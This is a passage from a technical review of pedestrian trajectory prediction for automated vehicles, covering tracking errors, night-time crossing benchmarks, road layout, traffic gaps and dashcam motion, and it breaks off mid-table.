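The formula also assumes that each error is independent of the last. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, point out that real tracking errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, partly because trackers smooth their output. A constant offset doesn't affect the estimated speed, but a slow drift does, and more frames don't average it away. If the estimated position drifts by 0.2 metres over a second, the speed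 is wrong by 0.2 metres per second whether the track contains 10 positions or 30.

Identity swaps are worse than either kind of noise. If the tracker switches to a person one metre away halfway through a track of 10 positions, the fitted speed is wrong by 1.5 metres per second, which is more than normal walking speed. That speed error alone puts the forecast about 3 metres off after two seconds.

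Weather and distance also determine how large $\sigma$ is. A vehicle that relies on a camera can estimate a pedestrian's distance from where the bottom of the bounding box meets the road. With the camera 1.5 metres above a flat road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by 0.27 metres for a person 20 metres away and by 1.1 metres for one 40 metres away. Lidar measures distance directly, but in fog it returns few points from 40 metres away.

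Hidden feet cause a larger error. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a test of eight detectors, found that hiding a pedestrian's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. A detector that does find the person may draw the box around only the visible part. If a snowbank hides the lowest 20 centimetres of a woman 20 metres away, her estimated distance from the same camera would be 23 metres. When she steps out from behind the snow, her estimated position jumps three metres towards the vehicle.

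### Predictors that receive real tracker output

Most researchers train and test predictors on tracks that people have labelled or corrected by hand. In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) found that driving predictors were substantially less accurate when they received the output of a real perception system instead. Retraining the predictors on that output was not enough to remove the loss.

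Da Silva Martins and colleagues tested three pedestrian predictors on tracker output from two sets of surveillance video, Oxford Town Centre and VIRAT. Using the same test tracks, they varied only how they trained the predictor or cleaned its input. The table shows minADE over 20 forecasts, in metres.

| Video and predictor | Trained on clean tracks | Clean training, input smoothed | Trained on tracker output | Trained with simulated noise | Simulated noise and a clean "teacher" |
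|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, VISTA | 1.57 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Oxford, MART | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Oxford, SingularTrajectory | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| VIRAT, VISTA | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| VIRAT, MART | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| VIRAT, SingularTrajectory | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The teacher is a second network that receives clean tracks during training, and the predictor learns to imitate its forecasts. Training with the teacher and the simulated noise cut the error by 32% to 64% compared with training on clean tracks alone. At least that much of the error therefore came from the mismatch between clean training tracks and noisy input, rather than from people being unpredictable. Training on the tracker's own output was less reliable and made VISTA worse on VIRAT.

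The kind of simulated noise added to the training tracks mattered most for VISTA. On the Oxford video, independent random errors in the tracks reduced VISTA's prediction error from 1.56 to 0.92 metres, while errors that persisted from frame to frame reduced it to 0.64 metres. MART's prediction error was nearly the same with both kinds of noise, at 0.60 metres with independent errors and 0.58 metres with persistent ones.

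Noisy input also made the forecasts overconfident. When VISTA had trained on clean tracks, its 95% prediction regions contained the true position only 26% of the time on the Oxford video. Training with simulated noise and the teacher raised this to 86%.

These results don't show the full effect of tracking errors on prediction, because the study didn't test the same predictors on clean input. The training and test data came from different parts of the same videos, so some people may appear in both. The cameras were fixed, whereas a vehicle's cameras move. The study also doesn't separate the results by weather or light.

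Some researchers leave out the tracker. *RealTraj* (2024) forecasts a pedestrian's path from all the detections in recent frames without matching detections to people. This keeps identity errors out of the forecast, but it can't recover a pedestrian the detector missed.

Missed pedestrians also distort the average displacement error (ADE), because researchers can calculate it only for people who received a forecast. Suppose a system detects 90 of 100 people by day and 60 of 100 at night, and its forecasts for them are off by 0.3 metres on average in both cases. The ADE is then the same, although 40 people at night have no forecast. *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* therefore plots ADE against the share of people tracked, which shows how many were missed.

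### NightSteps and crossing forecasts in the dark

Takken and You built the NightSteps benchmark from night-time dashcam video of Amsterdam, Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Madrid, New York and Tokyo. They used 115 clips, each showing the two seconds before a pedestrian either started to cross or did not. Five licensed drivers and two general-purpose AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the outcome.

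| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of five) | 88% | 76% | 86% | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 79% | 62% | 66% | 64% |
| Gemini | 60% | 35% | 53% | 43% |
| Always "not crossing" | 72% | none | 0% | 0% |

Only 32 of the 115 clips show a crossing, so always answering "not crossing" would be right 72% of the time. Gemini was less accurate than this baseline. ChatGPT got eight more clips right than the baseline, but with so few clips the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 71% to 86%, which includes 72%. Its recall is a better sign that it used the video, since it identified 21 of the 32 crossings.

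Detection problems explain some of the individual errors. In Hong Kong, the car approached quickly and the detector found a pedestrian late, leaving little time to judge what they would do. ChatGPT wrongly predicted a crossing, while Gemini and all five people were right. In New York, a lamppost interrupted detection of a poorly lit pedestrian. All five people still predicted the crossing, but Gemini did not.

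The benchmark probably makes night-time prediction look easier than it is. Takken and You kept only passages in which pedestrians were clearly visible and labelled only people their detector had already found, so anyone the detector missed completely is absent. One person decided all the correct answers, and each AI model received a series of clips in one chat, so its earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

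NightSteps has no matching daytime clips, so it cannot show how much darkness reduces accuracy. It also did not test a predictor designed for crossings. *TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) presents one such model, which uses the pedestrian's bounding box, the scene and the vehicle's speed. NightSteps does not include vehicle speed, so the model could not run on it unchanged. Landry and Akhloufi tested their model on JAAD and on PIE, which contains only clear-weather recordings.

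### Comparing day and night

The detection results above compare conditions but don't measure forecasts. The IDD-PeD comparison tests forecasts made from hand-drawn boxes, which leaves out detection errors, and its day and night errors differed by less than 10%. Together, these results suggest that darkness harms detection more than it harms a forecast made from a good track. But the two comparisons use different streets, cameras and measures, so their losses can't be added together.

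*PAVE* (2025) covers the whole process from raw sensor data to forecast, but it forecasts the vehicle's own movement. Its errors were slightly lower by day than by night and similar in clear and rainy weather. We can infer little about pedestrians from these results, because a vehicle can measure its own past movement without cameras, so darkness hardly affects that part of the input.

None of these studies directly measures how darkness affects pedestrian forecasts. Doing so would require running the same detector, tracker and predictor on the same streets by day and by night, counting the people who received no forecast, and comparing the errors for the rest.

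## How road layout affects prediction

Road layout affects prediction mainly through pedestrians' behaviour, whereas darkness and fog harm it mainly through the sensors. Layout influences where people cross, where they stop on the way and how many gaps in the traffic they need. It also rarely changes, so a vehicle can look it up in a stored map.

### Lanes, direction and gaps

Suppose a woman wants to cross without stopping, at 1.4 metres per second. If each lane is 3.35 metres wide, she needs 2.4 seconds per lane. The first lane must stay clear for 2.4 seconds, the second for 4.8, and so on. If vehicles arrive at random at a rate of $q$ per second in each lane and nobody brakes for her, the chance that all $n$ lanes stay clear long enough is

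$$P = \exp\!\left(-q\,\frac{w}{v}\cdot\frac{n(n+1)}{2}\right)$$

where $w$ is the lane width and $v$ her walking speed.

| Lanes | Chance of a clear walk, 600 vehicles an hour in each lane | Chance of a clear walk, 600 vehicles an hour in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 30% | 55% |
| 3 | 9% | 45% |
| 4 | 2% | 37% |

If traffic per lane stays the same as lanes are added, pedestrians can almost never cross four lanes without stopping, but if total traffic stays the same, they still can more than a third of the time. Much of the apparent effect of lane count therefore comes from the extra traffic that wide roads carry.

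When a gap long enough to cross the whole road is unlikely, people cross lane by lane. Khaki and Mohammadnazar (2021), in *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks*, filmed 277 people at a marked crossing without a signal in Tehran. Crossing the three lanes, 11 metres in total, takes eight seconds at the pedestrians' average speed of 1.37 metres per second, but the average gap between vehicles was only 3.3 seconds. About 83% of the pedestrians used "rolling" gaps, meaning they entered the first lane and expected a gap to open in the next. In the fitted model, a person accepts a two-second gap 7% of the time in the first lane, 27% in the second and 64% in the third. These percentages are less certain than the increase from lane to lane, because the paper also gives 60% as the general acceptance rate for a two-second gap and 2.75 seconds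 as the gap that half of people accept, which can't both be right.

A predictor that outputs a single path handles such decisions poorly. Suppose a woman at the edge of the second lane faces a two-second gap in traffic. There is a 27% chance that she walks on, which would put her 2.7 metres further after two seconds, and a 73% chance that she waits. A network trained to minimise squared error would predict the average of the two outcomes, 0.7 metres into the lane. That forecast is wrong by 2.0 metres if she goes and 0.7 metres if she waits.

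In simulations from *Intend-Wait-Cross* (2022), pedestrians who considered only the nearest lane waited less at the kerb than those who needed the whole road to be clear, but they could get stuck in the middle of the road when a vehicle changed lanes or a signal altered the traffic.

The direction of traffic matters because pedestrians can lengthen a gap between cars by walking in the same direction as the traffic. If cars travel at 30 km/h, a pedestrian who moves with them at one metre per second lengthens a five-second gap to 5.7 seconds. On a two-way street, the same movement shortens a five-second gap in the opposite lane to 4.5 seconds. People therefore have more reason to cross diagonally on one-way streets, although nobody appears to have tested whether this affects trajectory predictions.

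Wider lanes also increase the gap in traffic that pedestrians need. A standard traffic engineering formula sets the shortest acceptable gap at $L/S + F$, where $L$ is the crossing length, $S$ the walking speed and $F$ a safety margin in seconds. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, widening a lane from 2.5 to 3 metres adds 0.36 seconds to this gap. This fits the six-variable virtual reality experiment, in which wider lanes lengthened the wait at the kerb but had no consistent effect on trajectory error.

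There is hardly any evidence on how the number of lanes affects predictions. No study covered here measures prediction error while varying the number of lanes and holding vehicle speed and flow constant. Researchers who use virtual reality seldom have room for a wide road. Zou, Ogle and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings*, found that most earlier experiments with automated vehicles used one or two lanes. They also cite a review in which 87% of the studies had one-way traffic.

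In field observations, the effect of lane count is confounded with other differences between sites. *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossing* (2018) reports that nobody crossed against the red light at a six-lane site in Japan, and that pedestrians started crossing later after the light turned green on four-lane roads than on two-lane ones. The six-lane road may also have had faster or denser traffic. A regression could separate the effects of lane count and traffic only if the sample included wide, quiet roads as well as narrow, busy ones.

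### Pedestrians hidden behind a car

On a road with two lanes in the same direction, a car that stops for a pedestrian can hide her from a vehicle in the next lane. Suppose a car has stopped in the kerb lane and a woman is crossing two metres in front of it as an automated vehicle approaches in the second lane. Both vehicles are 1.8 metres wide and centred in 3.35-metre lanes. When the automated vehicle is 20 metres from her, its camera can see her only once she is 2.3 metres from the kerb. She enters the vehicle's path 1.3 seconds later, when she is 4.1 metres from the kerb.

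Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car 1.3 seconds before she is in front of the automated vehicle. If the predictor needs half a second of observation, only 0.8 seconds remain. Many predictors use 1.6 seconds or more, so she would be in front of the vehicle before they had observed her for long enough. If the cameras had seen her earlier on the pavement, the tracker could use those observations only if it recognised her as the same person when she reappeared.

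Bokkasam and colleagues measured how hiding part of a pedestrian's observed sequence affects forecasts in their Indian dashcam dataset, IDD-PeD. Mean squared error rose by 29% for PIETraj and 22% for MTN, which rely heavily on images, and by 44% for BiTraP and 42% for SGNet, which use bounding boxes. The boxes were drawn by hand, so these results leave out the effect of late detections and lost tracks, and accuracy would probably fall further on a real vehicle.

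### Medians and centre lanes

Zou and colleagues asked 50 people to cross a virtual four-lane road between intersections, with automated vehicles travelling at up to 20 miles per hour. Each person crossed an undivided road, one with a central lane for left turns and one with a raised median, which gave 1,331 crossings in total. The number of lanes never changed, so the differences between the layouts come from the centre of the road.

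| Compared with the undivided road | Left-turn lane | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the kerb | 0.8 s shorter | 1.2 s shorter |
| Wait in the middle | 4.7 s longer | 5.9 s longer |
| Time spent walking | 0.5 s shorter | 0.7 s shorter |
| Total crossing time | 3.5 s longer | 4.0 s longer |

These differences and the overall average imply that people waited about 0.7 seconds in the middle of the undivided road and 6.6 seconds on the median. People crossing the road with a median started sooner because they needed a gap in only two lanes at a time. In the earlier calculation, with 600 vehicles an hour in each lane, a pedestrian has a 2% chance of being able to cross the whole road without waiting. With a median, the chance is 30% for each half.

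Pedestrians may stop at a median, as they do at a kerb, which makes their paths harder to predict. If a woman is 1.4 metres from the median and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, the constant-velocity model places her 1.4 metres beyond it after two seconds. That forecast is correct if she keeps walking, but it is off by 1.4 metres if she stops at the median. Once she is standing there, her track no longer shows when she will leave. With an average wait of 6.6 seconds, pedestrians would set off within the two seconds in up to 30% of the two-second forecasts made while they wait.

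This may explain why a median raised the trajectory error in Kalatian and Farooq's experiment, although Zou and colleagues measured only pedestrians' behaviour, not prediction error. Their participants may also have been more patient or more trusting than people on a real street, because 33 of the 50 were under 30 and all knew that the vehicles drove themselves. People waited longer on the median when some of the vehicles drove in groups that never stopped, but the vehicles' behaviour made no clear difference to how long people waited in the middle of the undivided road.

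A median can make a crossing safer but harder to forecast. *Pedestrian crash causation analysis near bus stops* (2024) found significantly more pedestrian crashes on roads without medians and attributes this partly to unpredictable crossing behaviour. A person who stops on a median may be 1.4 metres from the forecast position but is out of the vehicle's path, while someone who stops between lanes on an undivided road is still exposed. In a virtual-reality experiment reported in *Decoding Pedestrian Stress on Urban Streets using Electrodermal Activity Monitoring* (2024), people who stood in the middle of a road without a median showed high arousal. Stress might make their next movement more abrupt, but the experiment did not test this.

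### Marked crossings

A zebra crossing gives pedestrians reason to expect drivers to stop and draws them away from the shortest path. Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024) studied both effects in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, with 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo. In virtual reality, participants crossed the same two-lane street with traffic in both directions. Cars drove at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds, and stopped only at the zebra crossing when someone was near it.

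In the scenes with a zebra, the German participants who used it accepted a median gap of 4.5 seconds, and those who crossed elsewhere accepted 5.5 seconds. The Japanese medians were 5.5 and 6.5 seconds. A model trained on gap acceptance at unmarked places would therefore predict too much waiting at a zebra. But the participants chose their own route, and a large gap is a reason to cross away from the zebra, so the one-second difference may reflect that choice as well as a greater willingness to accept a shorter gap at the zebra.

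Zhang and colleagues then forecast the whole crossing path without using any past positions. The models received data on the traffic and the person's waiting time and walking speed. A second version also received the position and speed of the cars and the distance to the zebra crossing when the person entered the road. A clustering algorithm sorted the real paths into three groups. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres for the best model at each stage. The best model was a neural network before entry and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) at entry.

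| Path | Germany, before entry | Japan, before entry | Germany, at entry | Japan, at entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the zebra | 0.669 | 0.626 | 0.491 | 0.481 |
| In between | 0.926 | 1.075 | 0.446 | 0.490 |
| Crosses directly | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.325 | 0.337 |

People whose paths lay between the zebra crossing and the direct route, whom Zhang and colleagues describe as hesitating over the zebra, were the hardest to predict before they stepped out. As they entered the road, they were no harder to predict than people who used the zebra, and people who crossed directly had become the easiest group. The marking therefore creates uncertainty mainly about which route a person will take. In Germany, about 4.6% of those who did not head for the zebra at first changed their minds while crossing.

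The random forest's error before entry fell from 0.727 to 0.632 metres, or 13%, when a separate step first classified whether the person would use the zebra crossing. Adding a label for the country did not reduce its error.

### Signals and streets without them

Signals give people a shared time to cross, but results from the IDD-PeD dataset are mixed on whether they make forecasts easier. The dataset has more than 5,000 annotated pedestrians from over 100 hours of driving, and most encounters took place without a signal or crosswalk. Bokkasam and colleagues describe people who pause, speed up or turn back after they have started to cross, and drivers who seldom yield even at crosswalks.

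Eight models that predict whether a person will cross all scored lower on IDD-PeD than on the older datasets JAAD and PIE. The best one, PCPA, had an AUC (the chance of ranking a crosser above a non-crosser) of 0.79 on JAAD, 0.86 on PIE and 0.71 on IDD-PeD. The "up to 15%" in the IDD-PeD paper's abstract refers to PCPA's fall of 15 percentage points from PIE, but a related model, MaskPCPA, fell by 25 points, from 0.86 to 0.61.

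These are the trajectory errors by road type and visibility, in squared pixels at 1.5 seconds:

| | PIETraj | MTN | BiTraP | SGNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalised | 1434 | 1215 | 296 | 281 |
| Not signalised | 2374 | 1765 | 341 | 329 |
| Pedestrian visible throughout | 2055 | 1565 | 301 | 289 |
| Pedestrian hidden for part of the sequence | 2658 | 1914 | 434 | 411 |

Without signals, the error was 66% higher for PIETraj, 45% higher for MTN and 15 to 17% higher for the other two models. Bokkasam and colleagues attribute the lower error at signals to fewer interactions and smoother walking. In their example of a successful forecast at a signal, the car carrying the camera is also stationary, which keeps the background of the image still. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the still camera rather than from how the pedestrians move.

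The forecasts of whether people would cross followed a different pattern. These are AUC scores, for which higher is better:

| | I3D | SF-GRU | PCPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalised / not signalised | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.72 |
| Visible / partly hidden | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| Day / night | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| No interaction / interaction with the car | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.69 |

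Two of the three models were worse at signalised places, where I3D did no better than guessing. A likely reason is that the decision to cross depends on the colour of the light, which a model can't infer from the pedestrian's posture or the half second of video before the decision. But once someone is walking on a green light, their path is usually simple. The signalised and unsignalised samples may also differ in other ways. Bokkasam and colleagues don't state whether a marked crosswalk without lights counts as signalised.

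Night lowered the crossing scores by 9 to 14 points, but trajectory errors differed by less than 10% between day and night. Interaction with the car lowered the crossing scores by only 2 to 4 points but at least doubled the trajectory errors of all four models. How much each condition matters to a planner therefore depends on whether it uses the crossing forecast or the trajectory forecast.

Comparing the trajectory errors with those from other datasets is much less reliable. SGNet's error was 88 squared pixels on PIE, 197 on JAAD and 310 on IDD-PeD, but these datasets were filmed with different cameras. Doubling a camera's focal length in pixels doubles every pixel error and quadruples the squared error for the same pedestrian and forecast. PIE also contains many frames filmed from a stationary car, whereas the median speed in IDD-PeD is 30 km/h. So although the error on IDD-PeD was 3.5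 times that on PIE, Indian pedestrians aren't necessarily 3.5 times as hard to predict. Comparisons within IDD-PeD avoid some of this problem, although pedestrians may still be closer to the camera in one group than in another.

### How a model receives the layout

A predictor can use the layout only if its input describes it. One way is to pass it the shapes in a digital map. Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Snapshot*, built a small network for the pedestrians in Argoverse 2, a dataset recorded from vehicles in traffic. The network, also called Snapshot, receives the map as follows:

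1. It takes the outlines of lanes, crosswalks and drivable areas within 20 metres of the pedestrian and splits them into short straight lines.
2. It rotates the map to match the pedestrian's heading and keeps the 100 closest lines.
3. It describes each line by six numbers: the type of area, the shape it belongs to, and the coordinates of its two ends.
4. It combines the lines with one second of movement by the pedestrian and the nearest road users, and outputs a six-second path.

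Without the map, the final displacement error (FDE) was 1.44 metres. It fell to 1.27 with 50 lines, 1.25 with 100 and 1.24 with 200. The closest lines therefore gave most of the 14% total reduction. That total roughly agrees with the Bosch ablation, in which a map lowered the ADE by 12% at four seconds.

Uhlemann and colleagues removed the whole map, so their result doesn't show whether the crosswalks, lanes or road edge helped most. The map input also has no category for medians or traffic light states. At best, the network could recognise a median as a place where cars can't drive.

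Researchers can instead draw zones by hand and give the network the pedestrian's zone as an input. Avineri and colleagues did this for a single four-armed intersection without signals in Aachen, Germany, using drone recordings from the inD dataset. One zone covers the zebra crossing and three cover places where people cross informally. At each time step the network receives one number per zone, which is 1 if the pedestrian is in that zone and 0 otherwise. It compresses these inputs over the eight-step observation window into two numbers and adds them to the pedestrian's positions. It processes the time to collision with up to nine vehicles in the same way.

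Both of the networks in the final comparison used the training rule that penalises large errors.

| | Positions only | With zones and time to collision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 0.190 m | 0.184 m | −3% |
| FDE | 0.503 m | 0.491 m | −2% |
| Samples with ADE above 1 m | 161 | 107 | −34% |
| Samples with FDE above 1 m | 6,033 | 5,655 | −6% |

The average gain is about a centimetre or less. The drop in large average displacement errors looks more useful, but it amounts to 54 overlapping samples out of 59,095, which may come from a few people. Avineri and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength on the network with context and used the same setting for both networks, which may favour the one with context. How much the zones contribute on their own is unknown, and zones drawn for one intersection can't be used at another, where people would cross informally in different places.

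The most direct input is a camera image, from which a network has to learn what a kerb or crosswalk looks like. An intermediate method first labels every pixel as road, pavement, vehicle and so on. MaskPCPA uses this method and was among the best models on JAAD and PIE, but its performance dropped the most on IDD-PeD. Bokkasam and colleagues suggest that the network was too small for such complex scenes, with 3 million parameters to PCPA's 31 million. An image can show a temporary barrier or parked car that the map lacks, but darkness and glare can degrade it.

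### The angle of approach

At an intersection, a turning vehicle may approach a pedestrian from behind, from the front or from the side. Most experiments test only right-angle approaches. Li and colleagues varied the approach angle, which is the difference between the two directions of travel. They collected 537 usable trials from 51 people who crossed the path of an automated shuttle in virtual reality. At 45 degrees the shuttle comes from behind and to the side, and at 135 degrees it comes from the front.

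| | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deviation from a straight line to the goal | 25 cm | 13 cm | 27 cm |
| FDE at two seconds, movement and shuttle distance only | 27.2 cm | 21.3 cm | 23.9 cm |
| FDE with gaze and situational context | 24.7 cm | 19.3 cm | 22.3 cm |
| Reduction | 9.4% | 9.3% | 6.9% |

At both oblique angles, people curved their paths towards a perpendicular crossing and strayed about twice as far from the straight line. Prediction error was highest at 45 degrees, where people had to turn their eyes and head furthest to see the shuttle. Gaze direction alone improved prediction most at that angle, probably because people glance over their shoulder before changing course.

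Across all angles, gaze and context together reduced the FDE by 8.5%, from 23.9 to 21.9 centimetres. Li and colleagues put each participant in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so this gain doesn't come from recognising people. Context alone reduced the FDE by 5.2%, but it also included the shuttle's behaviour and signals, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the angle. Context slightly worsened forecasts up to one second ahead and improved them from 1.5 seconds onwards, which suggests that layout matters more when recent movement is less informative. The shuttles drove at 15 km/h in a shared space without lanes or kerbs, so the size of the effect may differ at a real junction.

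### The same road in two countries

The same layout can produce different behaviour in different places. On the virtual street without a zebra, participants in Tokyo waited a median of 12.7 seconds and those in Saarbrücken 9.5. The median accepted gap was 6.5 seconds in both cities, but the German choices varied more. Zhang and colleagues trained their models in one country and tested them in the other. These are ADE values in metres, with no participant in both training and test data:

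| Forecast and country of the test | Trained in the same country | Trained in the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Before entry, Germany | 0.739 | 0.735 |
| Before entry, Japan | 0.837 | 1.207 |
| At entry, Germany | 0.427 | 0.438 |
| At entry, Japan | 0.465 | 0.468 |

Training the neural network on German data raised its error on Japanese participants by 44% before they stepped out, mostly because it failed on those who crossed directly. Training it on Japanese data didn't change its error on German participants. At the moment of entry, where the figures come from the random forest, the country of training hardly mattered in either direction. A vehicle that moves to a new country may therefore lose more accuracy in predicting who will cross, and where, than in predicting how they walk once they are on the road. Because the experiment used one city per country and a single virtual street,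 it can't show whether the difference is between Germany and Japan or between two groups of 60 people.

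## How traffic and the vehicle's own motion affect prediction

Whether a pedestrian crosses depends on the gaps in traffic and on how long a gap she needs, which varies with the road's lanes and medians. Her choice affects the forecast path, because two seconds later she will be several metres into the road if she took the gap and still at the kerb if she rejected it. The vehicle's own motion also makes prediction harder, because it changes her apparent path in the camera image.

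### How people judge an approaching car

In *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2023) used data from 60 people who crossed a 3.5-metre-wide virtual lane through the gap between two cars. The cars drove at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour and were two to five seconds apart. People crossed more often when the gap was longer, but for gaps of the same duration they also crossed more often in front of faster cars.

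The researchers explain this by how quickly the car's image grows in the pedestrian's eye. For a car of width $w$ at distance $Z$ and speed $v$, the angle it fills grows at the rate

$$\dot{\theta} = \frac{w\,v}{Z^2 + w^2/4}$$

A car that is four seconds away is 45 metres away at 25 miles per hour and 63 metres away at 35. The faster car's image grows more slowly, so it looks less threatening. The fitted probability of accepting the gap is

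$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-V}} \qquad V = -2.14\,\ln\dot{\theta} - 9.95$$

With a car 1.95 metres wide, as in the experiment, this gives:

| Gap | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 18% | 25% | 31% |
| 4 s | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 5 s | 66% | 74% | 80% |

A predictor that receives the gap only in seconds would miss this difference. At a fixed distance, speed has the opposite effect because a faster car arrives sooner. This may be why people accepted fewer gaps as vehicles went faster in a field study that Khaki and Mohammadnazar cite.

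People who accepted a short gap also stepped out sooner after the first car had passed. A predictor that assumes an average delay would place them too close to the kerb.

### What waiting reveals

In a second Leeds experiment, people faced a stream of cars with gaps of 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 6 seconds, followed by three more gaps. The acceptance rate was 27.9% for the first three-second gap, 10.5% for the second and 8.1% for the third. Tian and colleagues conclude that people compare gaps. In their fitted model, the odds of accepting a gap are 72% lower if the person has already rejected one at least as good, and 39% lower if a better gap follows.

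Selection could produce the same pattern. If 28% of people always accepted three-second gaps and the rest never did, the acceptance rate would fall from 28% to zero without anyone changing their mind.

It is hard to tell whether waiting makes pedestrians impatient, because cautious people wait longer and then choose longer gaps, which can hide any impatience in the individual. In a virtual-reality experiment in Germany and Japan, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean gap accepted by German participants fell from 6.2 to 5.5 seconds as the number of gaps they had let pass rose from two to five, but rose from 5.9 to 6.2 seconds as their waiting time rose from 5 to 25 seconds.

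The traffic gaps a pedestrian has rejected are probably more informative for a predictor than the time the pedestrian has spent waiting. Few models could use these gaps, because a half-second observation window is shorter than a single gap.

### A two-lane crossing against a four-second gap

Suppose the woman at the kerb wants to cross two lanes, a distance of 6.7 metres, and the next car in each lane will reach her crossing point in four seconds. At 1.4 metres per second, she needs 4.8 seconds to cross. If she sets off at once and nobody brakes, she will be 5.6 metres from the kerb when the cars arrive, in the path of the one in the far lane. The shortest acceptable gap is $L/S + F$, where $L$ is the crossing distance, $S$ is her walking speed and $F$ is the safety margin. With a margin of one second, this gives 5.8 seconds for both lanes and 3.4 seconds for the near lane alone, so a four-second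 gap is long enough to cross only the near lane.

| What she does | Speed | Distance into the road after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| Walks normally and relies on the far car to slow down | 1.4 m/s | 2.8 m |
| Hurries and reaches the far kerb as the cars arrive | 1.7 m/s | 3.4 m |
| Runs and arrives with a second to spare | 2.2 m/s | 4.5 m |

The constant-velocity model predicts zero metres in every case. A model that correctly predicts she will go, but assumes she walks at a normal pace, is still wrong by 1.7 metres if she runs.

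Pedestrians tend to cross faster when the gap between cars is shorter. In *Analysis of the Effect of Human-Machine Co-Driving Vehicle on Pedestrian Crossing Speed* (Wang, Xu and Jiang, 2022), 30 students crossed a virtual two-lane road with cars three to seven seconds apart. Crossing speed had a correlation of −0.34 with the time between cars and 0.09 with vehicle speed, so the gap explained only a small part of the variation in crossing speed, and vehicle speed almost none.

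An approaching car can also change what a pedestrian does. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people start to cross earlier when a yielding car approaches slowly or stops further from the crossing. It also describes people who step out, judge the gap too small and retreat. If a pedestrian walks out at 1.4 metres per second and turns back at the same speed after one second, she is at the kerb again after two seconds. A constant-velocity prediction made when she stepped out would put her 2.8 metres into the road. When the approaching car is the automated vehicle itself, her path depends partly on a plan that the vehicle has not yet made.

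### Forecast errors in traffic

Most gap studies measure whether people cross, but *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues, 2020) also measures errors in the forecast path. Thirty people walking on a treadmill made 540 crossings of a virtual two-lane, one-way street with automated cars. The model assigns each person to one of four states (approaching, waiting, crossing or walking away) and assumes constant velocity within each state. When a gap in traffic opens near a waiting person, a classifier estimates whether they will take it, using the car's distance and speed, the waiting time and other inputs. If it predicts that they will, the model draws a starting delay and a walking speed from the recorded data.

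This model had lower average, final and root mean square errors than the constant-velocity model, and the difference grew with the prediction horizon. The car's distance mattered most to the classifier. Removing it lowered F1 from 0.74 to 0.63, while removing the car's speed lowered it only to 0.73. The setting favoured the model because every participant had been told to cross, whereas on a real street some people standing at the kerb don't intend to cross and may, for example, be waiting for a bus.

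The gains are smaller on recorded traffic. Zhang and Berger (2023), in *Analyzing Factors Influencing Pedestrian Behavior in Urban Traffic Scenarios using Deep Learning*, forecast 4.8 seconds ahead on Waymo's public driving data. A recurrent network that used only past positions had an average displacement error of 0.392 metres for all pedestrians and 0.414 metres, or 6% more, for those in front of the ego-vehicle. They attribute the difference to more complicated interactions, but they also trained the network for people in front on fewer people. Adding the ego-vehicle's relative position and speed lowered the error for people in front to 0.400 metres. Adding other pedestrians instead lowered it to 0.396, while adding the ego-vehicle, other pedestrians and all other vehicles together lowered it only to 0.404.

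An earlier thesis, *Predicting Pedestrian Behavior in Urban Traffic Scenarios Using Deep Learning Methods* (Zhang, 2022), reports that modelling vehicles cut the average displacement error (ADE) of recurrent networks by 7.46%. That figure matches the reduction relative to Social-LSTM, which performed worse than the plain recurrent network. The reduction relative to the plain network is 5.1%, from 0.392 to 0.372 metres.

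None of these studies reports the error separately for slow and fast traffic, or for sparse and dense traffic. The closest evidence comes from Kalatian and Farooq, who found in a SHAP ranking that higher speed limits and denser flow raised the error, and from Avineri and colleagues, who tested a time-to-collision input only together with crossing zones.

### What a moving camera records

A predictor that works on dashcam images forecasts where the box around a pedestrian will be in the picture. The box moves when she moves, and also when the car does. If she is $X$ metres to the side of the camera and $Z$ metres ahead, her horizontal position in the image is $x = fX/Z$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. When the car drives straight ahead at speed $V$ and she moves sideways at speed $u$, the box moves at

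$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{f}{Z}\left(u + \frac{XV}{Z}\right)$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a woman is 20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right.

| Her movement | Car stationary | Car at 10 m/s |
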